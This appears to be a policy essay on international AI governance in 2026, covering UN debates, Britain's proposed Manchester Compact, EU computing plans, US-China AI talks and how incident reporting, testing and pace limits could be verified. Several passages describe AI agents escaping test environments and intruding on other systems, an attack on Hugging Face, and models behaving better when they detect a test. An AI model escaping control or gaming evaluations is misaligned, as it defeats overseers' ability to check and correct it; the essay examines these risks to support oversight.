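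The governments then stated their own positions. The table draws on an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), and a Chinese-language report, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026).

| Government | What it wanted | Where |
|---|---|---|
| France | International regulation, as with the atom | The UN |
| Britain | A single set of global standards | The G20, which Britain will chair in 2027 |
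| United States | No pause and no new global governance structure | No forum proposed; allies would share in American technology |
| China | Freedom for each country to choose its AI technology, and no exclusive groups | The UN as the main channel |
| Russia | Controls that each state sets for itself | Talks between governments, by consensus |

Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Council that the executives were saying "in stark terms" that the world could not leave it to them to prevent disaster, and that they were right. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said these warnings were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a new global structure.

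Fu Cong, China's ambassador, objected to countries forming cliques and forcing others to take sides. He named no country, but the description fits both American chip controls and the coalition of democracies that Amodei had proposed in June. According to 东南网's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), which carries Xinhua's Chinese text, Fu invited more countries to join an alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which he called the first intergovernmental organisation for AI.

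The Council could not have turned any of this into law, because the United States and Russia, which both hold vetoes, opposed rules imposed from above, for different reasons. The session put the disagreement on record and gave developers a very large audience. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the week's calls for pacing and coordination but said the situation required practical solutions.

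### The Manchester Compact and the Geneva summit

Britain's plan became more specific on 30 November, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations should unite behind one principle, that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the agreement he wants from the G20, which he calls the Manchester Compact. It has four guardrails:

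1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. AI serves the public, in science and medicine for example, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third could become duties almost immediately, because a law can require a report or an inspection. The first is a goal nobody yet knows how to guarantee, so a government that signed it would be promising something its developers cannot do. The British AI Security Institute is to publish details of possible standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, which should clarify what a signatory would have to do.

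The G20 has a large advantage over the September declaration because the United States and China are already members. It also works by consensus, so a compact could contain only what both of them accept. Kratsios had objected to new structures, and Burnham's four guardrails do not require any. A compact under which each country applied common standards through its own institutions might overcome that objection, but no body would check whether countries complied.

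Burnham consulted the developers one at a time. He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis the Saturday before, and planned to speak to Altman later. Executives can be franker about their competitors in separate calls. But Burnham would then have to judge whether any differences in their accounts of how close AI is to improving itself reflected evidence or commercial interest. The AI Security Institute, which also briefed him, exists partly to make such judgments.

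Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Burnham had indicated international principles should come before a British AI bill. A common standard would spare British companies from following two sets of rules. But by putting the principles first, Britain risks waiting for the least willing G20 member before using powers it already has at home.

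The Geneva summit in June 2027 will fall within Britain's G20 presidency. Unlike the G20, the summit is open to companies, so developers and institutes could agree there on how to run a test, while G20 governments decide whether to require it. Without this division of work, officials might negotiate two similar texts in the same year, and a reluctant country could sign the one with weaker commitments.

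### Europe looks for capacity

EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November and talked mostly about catching up. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) reported that Ursula von der Leyen described plans for seven "gigafactories", very large computing centres, at a cost of about €30 billion. She estimated that Europe's wider technological sovereignty would cost €500 billion or more. Two weeks later the EU's envoy for industrial AI wanted Europe to have 15% of the world's computing capacity by 2030, according to EUbusiness.

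The EU already had the strongest law on frontier models, so it had less need than Britain to talk about principles. Its leaders had also watched Washington switch off two of Anthropic's models in June. A European regulator can hardly threaten to keep a model out of its market if another government may withdraw it first and European hospitals and banks have nothing to replace it with. Computing centres would make Europe's rules easier to enforce, though they would not produce a frontier developer by themselves.

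### China's warnings and the talks with Washington

China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). That month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

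Although the essay does not bind Chinese developers and the planning agency's announcement is not a law, both are relevant to the American argument against slowing down, which usually assumes that China would never slow down. Officials in Beijing can now discuss loss of control without contradicting the party's own journal.

Xi Jinping arrived in Washington for a state visit on the day of the Security Council meeting. By the time he left, the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a round in November, and to open a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House said both leaders had agreed to use that term, according to CBS News'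 *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua continued to use "artificial intelligence".

The channel could be useful if, for example, agents belonging to the imaginary Northlight escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese bank. Beijing might well mistake the attack for an American military operation. A prompt message saying that it was an accident, with enough technical detail to stop the agents, could prevent retaliation. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 for similar reasons.

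But sending the message means admitting a failure and revealing what the agents can do, so the sender will be tempted to wait. The government also has to know about the accident, and it may not know if Northlight has no duty to report it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

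Within days of Xi's visit, Trump publicly rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. But by late October, officials were discussing whether AI cooperation could be one of the results of the leaders' next meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026).

That meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the summit of APEC, a group of Pacific Rim economies. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) summarises the public exchange. The two leaders apparently agreed on more in private. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that they had agreed that military decisions that use AI should always involve humans, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. This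 covers far more than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden, which was only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it is one American official's description of a conversation, and "involve" could mean that an officer chooses each target or only that an officer switches the system on.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) went further and reported an agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety. BigGo Finance is a weak source for such a large claim, and "minimum guardrails" could mean very little. Stan's *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China’s Chen Xu says* (2026) reported that a Chinese official had also announced a consensus among APEC's members on safe AI use.

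The United States had tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) found the arguments over export controls unresolved after it. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cited analysts who thought the new curbs would test the détente. In late 2026, the United States therefore opposed global rules, had a few understandings with Beijing, and was still trying to keep China behind in AI. Opposing global rules was compatible with the understandings, since two presidents can reach one without a new institution. But trying to keep China behind made the understandings harder to extend.

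### Rules for anyone who sells in a market

Governments can coordinate in three ways, which depend on the developers to very different degrees. The easiest is for a country or bloc to set rules for everyone who sells there, as the EU does with its AI Act. If several large markets adopt similar rules, developers may find it cheaper to follow the strictest ones everywhere.

This route does not require the developers to be united. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice but still has to obey the Act. Most of the signatories of the September declaration could require tests before release within their own borders without permission from the US, China or OpenAI.

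Disunity among developers may even help a regulator. Suppose Northlight earns 100 a year in a country whose government introduces a test that costs 20. Northlight can threaten to leave, but it would lose 100 to save 20, and the country would still have a frontier model because Calder would take over Northlight's customers. If all the developers left together, the country would have no frontier model, and its government might give in. Such a joint boycott would be hard to defend under competition law. American lawyers who stopped work together to seek higher fees lost an antitrust case over it.

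A single developer can still cause trouble by holding back a product, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld from the EU a model that could interpret images. Other governments can apply more pressure. Washington could answer a foreign testing rule with tariffs, or use an export order to withdraw the models altogether. Small markets are the most exposed because a developer loses little by leaving them, so these markets have the most to gain from adopting the same rule as their neighbours.

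Verification is comparatively simple here. The regulator can demand documents, buy access to the model like any customer and test it. But tests can be fooled. Volkswagen's diesel cars could recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it, and an AI model may also behave better when it detects a test. Inspectors would therefore also need some access to training records and to how the company itself uses the model.

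The main gap is the period before an AI system is sold. A rule that applies only when a company sells something would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face or the unreleased models that found the cryptographic weaknesses. A second gap is openly available models, which no regulator can recall.

### Standards that need the developers' help

The second route is to agree on how to measure capabilities, run tests and report incidents. Governments cannot do this well alone, because they need to know how real models fail.

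Incident reporting had wider support in 2026 than almost any other idea. It appears in the September declaration, the proposals of all four guests at the Security Council, the Manchester Compact and the agreement between Trump and Xi, but the versions differ. Amodei wanted notification of incidents that matter to global security, which would be a short list. Altman wanted secure channels between people who need to know. Delangue wanted full records, which would let outsiders check a company's account but might also expose customers' data and show attackers a working method.

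A shared definition of a reportable incident has to come first, for the reason Bengio gave. Suppose two developers, Northlight and Calder, each have ten cases in one year of agents escaping their test environments, and two of the ten reach somebody else's computers. Northlight reports all ten escapes and Calder reports only the two intrusions, so newspapers call Calder five times safer. The following year Northlight adopts Calder's definition, and the public no longer learns about escapes that don't reach other people's computers.

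For this route, governments need help from several developers but not all. Three companies with different models could supply enough cases for a good definition, and a government could then impose it on a fourth through the rules for its own market. One developer can block the work only if it alone has a capability that the testers need to study. For example, when the UK institute tries to write a test for AI that improves itself, a single company may have the only relevant model.

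Unity among the developers would almost be enough to get the standard written, but it would not make anyone follow it. Governments could also hinder the work. The June order barred Anthropic from supplying its models to foreigners, so a tester in London would presumably have needed an American licence. The Chinese government could likewise keep Chinese developers out of the work, and a standard written without them might fit their models badly, especially the open ones.

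The verification needed is moderate. A second institute can check a capability test by repeating it on the same model and comparing the results. The network of government AI institutes is well placed to arrange this. Incident reports are harder to verify, because a company that hides a failure looks the same as one that had none. An embedded evaluator who can read the logs could tell them apart. Protecting employees who report hidden incidents would also help, and would cost governments almost nothing.

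### Limits on pace

A limit on how fast frontier AI advances needs both the United States and China, and either can block it by declining to take part. No third country can take their place. If all the signatories of the September declaration slowed down, the frontier would advance at almost the same pace.

Unity among developers achieves least by itself in international coordination. If every American developer agreed to pace development, they would still face competition law at home and faster rivals in China. Even an agreement that included DeepSeek and Alibaba would last only as long as both governments allowed it, and either might want a stronger model for its armed forces. United developers could make a treaty easier to negotiate by telling both governments that they can accept a limit and by showing how to measure it, but they cannot replace the treaty.

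It would also need by far the most verification. Suppose both countries slow to a fraction *r* of full speed, and one secretly returns to full speed. It gains 1 − *r* months of progress for every month that it cheats. If inspectors take *d* months to notice, its total gain is

(1 − *r*)*d* months.

A country willing to fall at most *T* months behind must therefore catch a violation within *T*/(1 − *r*) months. If *T* is one month, the deadlines are as follows.

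| Agreed speed | Time to detect a violation |
|---|---|
| Three-quarters | 4 months |
| Half | 2 months |
| A quarter | 1⅓ months |

A gentle limit gives inspectors more time but makes small breaches harder to detect. If AI is already speeding up AI research, a month's advantage matters more and the deadlines get shorter.

Large data centres are the most promising target for inspectors, because they need tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, both of which are hard to hide. But any cap on computing power would have to keep falling as developers found better methods. Suppose, for illustration, that these methods triple what developers can get from the same computing power each year, and the treaty allows effective computing power to grow by only 50% a year. The cap would then have to halve every year (1.5/3). After three years it would be an eighth of its original level,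 and inspectors would have to visit much smaller sites that nobody worried about at the start.

Neither government has accepted inspections of this kind, and the incident channel falls far short of them. It may still be the right first step, because it would give officials in both countries practice at telling each other unwelcome facts about their own models. If one side later found that the other had kept quiet about a serious escape, it would also have some evidence of how the other might behave under a treaty.

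### Would a united industry weaken public control?

There is a credible argument that unity would leave governments weaker, although the case for it so far has rested on what it would let them do.

Legislators rely on rival companies to contradict one another. In March, OpenAI changed its military contract to cover purchased data, days after Anthropic publicly pointed out the gap. If the two companies had agreed on the original wording, far fewer people might have noticed the gap. A united industry could also write the standard, supply the experts who defend it, and threaten to leave any country that asked for more. Better relations among the few companies would not resolve the concentration of power that Bengio listed among his three threats, or the gap between those companies and everyone else that worried Delangue.

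In 1954 the main American tobacco companies published a joint statement promising to cooperate with public health authorities and to fund research into smoking. For decades they used that research to cast doubt on the evidence that cigarettes cause cancer. The strategy worked because the companies stayed united, since no large company had an interest in breaking with the others.

But the effect of a united front depends heavily on what the companies unite about. Altman and Amodei went to the Security Council to describe a danger, whereas the tobacco companies joined forces to deny one. Officials learn more if developers agree on what counts as an incident and hand over their logs. Nor has the present disunity obviously protected the public, since three different plans for testing gave a hesitant government reasons to wait. Altman was also hardly demanding that companies govern themselves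 when he told the Council that "labs in San Francisco" should not make the most important decisions alone.

That last point deserves less weight than the others. A company risks little by asking for public control when the government with the most power over it has already ruled that out, and neither executive can have expected the Council to act. The rest of the reply is sound for joint statements of facts and measurements, which outsiders can check, but much weaker for agreements about what the law should require. A joint text on how to count escapes would strengthen a regulator, but one saying that no country should demand more than one outside audit a year would weaken it, even if every signatory sincerely believed that one was enough.

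Governments can reduce the danger by keeping control of the drafting. If a public institute defines what counts as an incident, receives the raw logs and invites start-ups, open-model developers and independent scientists to help write the standard, the largest companies can contribute without deciding the result. Developers should also stay free to say publicly that the standard is too weak, and should never give up that freedom in a deal with rivals.
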